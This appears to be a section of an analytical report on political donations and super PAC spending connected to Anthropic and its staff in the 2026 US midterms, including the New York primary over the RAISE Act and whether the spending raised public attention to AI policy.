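News reports disagreed about the size of the staff donations and the number of donors. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage, found totals from $1.26 million to $2.2 million and either four or five donors. The itemised gifts listed by Citation Needed resolve most of the disagreement. Excluding Amodei's, they total $2,154,900, which rounds to $2.2 million, so the $1.26 million figure is too low. The Stochastic Parrot counted four donors and $2,149,900 because it checked only the forty largest gifts, and Jermyn's was too small to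 be among them.

The $2.2 million leaves out some staff donations to the network. Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs, and Lofgren gave $5,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, according to Transformer. These donations bring the staff total to about $2.36 million, or $3.36 million including Amodei.

The super PAC Public First passed about $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent most of its money supporting Bores. People at Anthropic therefore probably helped pay for that support, though as individuals. Reports that "Anthropic" spent money on the midterms are more accurate if they mean its employees.

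Lobbying is a separate expense. Axios reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on it in the second quarter, compared with $5.99 million for Meta, $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft. The Stochastic Parrot calculated $2.89 million for Anthropic by adding up the reports of all ten organisations that lobbied for the company. That total probably counts some money twice, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays to outside lobbying firms.

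### The New York primary

The two networks' main contest was over a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future's chief target was Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.2 million against him, while Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million supporting him. On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family.

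The Public First network lost despite outspending its rival, Think Big, by nearly two to one, but Lasher also had support from outside the AI groups. The former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Lasher, whom observers already expected to win, Fortune (2026) reported. Bloomberg's and Think Big's money together came to more than $18 million, so Bores did not have the advantage that the AI groups' figures alone suggest.

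The attacks may even have helped Bores. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the flood of advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

The result was not a vote against AI regulation either, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the final version of the Act. It had opposed Bores largely because he pushed for a stronger one. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that Bores's loss did not indicate that future candidates would avoid the issue.

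An election can also influence politicians who aren't standing in it. A political observer told Fortune that groups like these spend partly to send a signal. A state legislator who watched the race would have learned that writing a strong AI law could attract $8 million in attacks and $15 million in support. Public First Action's founders had promised that no official would "stand alone" in backing safeguards, so that signal may have had some value to the group even though Bores lost. Its effect is very hard to measure because the evidence would be bills that legislators did or didn't write.

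Anthropic announced its second gift four weeks after the primary, so the money could not have affected the race, even indirectly, unless Public First Action already knew it was coming.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). A swing that large makes it hard to credit any single group with a Democratic victory or blame it for a Republican defeat.

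The Public First network had spent money in three of the competitive races that White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed as decided the next day:

- **Colorado's 8th district:** the network spent about $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.
- **Nebraska's Senate seat:** Pete Ricketts, a Republican whom the network had supported with $263,000 in his primary, won.
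- **Alabama's 2nd district:** Rhett Marques, a Republican whom it had supported with $960,000 in his primary, lost to the Democratic incumbent.

The network's best result was in Colorado, where it opposed a sitting member of Congress and he lost. But he was a Republican in a competitive district in a very good year for Democrats. Rutinel had also received $977,000 of primary support from another super PAC that campaigns on AI regulation. In Nebraska, a cryptocurrency network spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent in the general election, about fifty times what the Public First network had spent on the primary.

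Leading the Future's most expensive general election race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it spent $5.2 million on the Republican Darline Graham, including money for her primary runoff. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that most of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election went to safe seats, and that it finished with just over $20 million left.

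Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Marques's defeat is one reason to doubt that the results reflected voters' views on regulation. In the closest races, most Republicans with either network's backing lost, so party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI dispute paid for the advertisements.

#### Why win rates prove little

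CNBC found that by the end of June, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won. So had every Public First candidate except Bores, which gave that network 10 wins in 11 races. But Public First had spent between two thirds and three quarters of its total outlay by then on Bores's race, depending on whose figure for that race is right.

A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. It may have good reasons to do this, such as gaining the goodwill of future lawmakers, but nobody can tell from its win rate whether its money changed a result.

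A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modelled, claimed a success rate of about 92% for 2026. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

Competitive races are a better test, but still not a good one, because groups choose whom to support. They may prefer candidates who are already gaining in the polls or try to rescue those who are falling behind. To estimate the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare candidates who received it with similar ones who didn't, allowing for party, district and other spending. The Public First network spent money in 14 races, and more than half of it went to one race, so there are too few cases for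 a reliable answer.

### Whether the second gift raised public attention

Anthropic's stated aim was to raise the salience of AI policy, so the right measure of its own gift is whether the gift raised salience, rather than election results.

The public record does not show what the second $20 million paid for. Election filings don't cover spending on general education or lobbying, and they don't show whether any of the money went to advertisements about Mythos or cyberattacks.

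The network's campaign advertisements are easier to study, and some could not have drawn attention to AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns connected with the two networks and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. In Texas, the Public First network supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with messages favourable to or critical of Donald Trump, depending on the audience. This is a normal way to win votes, but it would have taught viewers nothing about AI safeguards. If Public First Action did draw attention to AI policy, it probably did so through the educational work that the filings leave out.

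Polls do not settle the question. The 69% in the poll that Anthropic cited in February measured support for more regulation, not how much AI mattered to voters. In November, Tech Insider's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) gave a figure for something closer to that. The difference between the two numbers is meaningless because they measure different things. A fair test would use the same question before and after July, and compare places where Public First Action had advertised with places where it had not.

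Other evidence suggests that the gift could have had only a small effect on national opinion. Koltai reported that spending on political advertising for the midterms had passed $11 billion by the end of October. Even if the group spent all of Anthropic's second gift on advertising before the election, that would be less than 0.2% of the total. A small budget can still influence a few states or a few hundred legislators.

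Attention to AI legislation was also rising before the gift. Carson told CNBC in early July that he had seen more bills and more discussion of AI legislation as concern grew about powerful models such as Mythos and Fable. He had an interest in saying so, but his account fits the order of events. If he is right, the announcement of Mythos Preview and the dispute over Fable 5 had already drawn much attention to the issue before Anthropic gave $20 million to continue that effort.

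By November, the AI issue that most visibly moved voters was data centres, the buildings that house the computers companies use to train and run their models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to them with helping to shape key races, and Stan reported that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Anthropic had not asked for attention to data centres in its July statement, and it needs them itself. Someone who votes against one because of noise or electricity prices may have no opinion on independent evaluators or a power to block dangerous models. AI can therefore become a much more important election issue without Congress getting any closer to the rules Anthropic wants.
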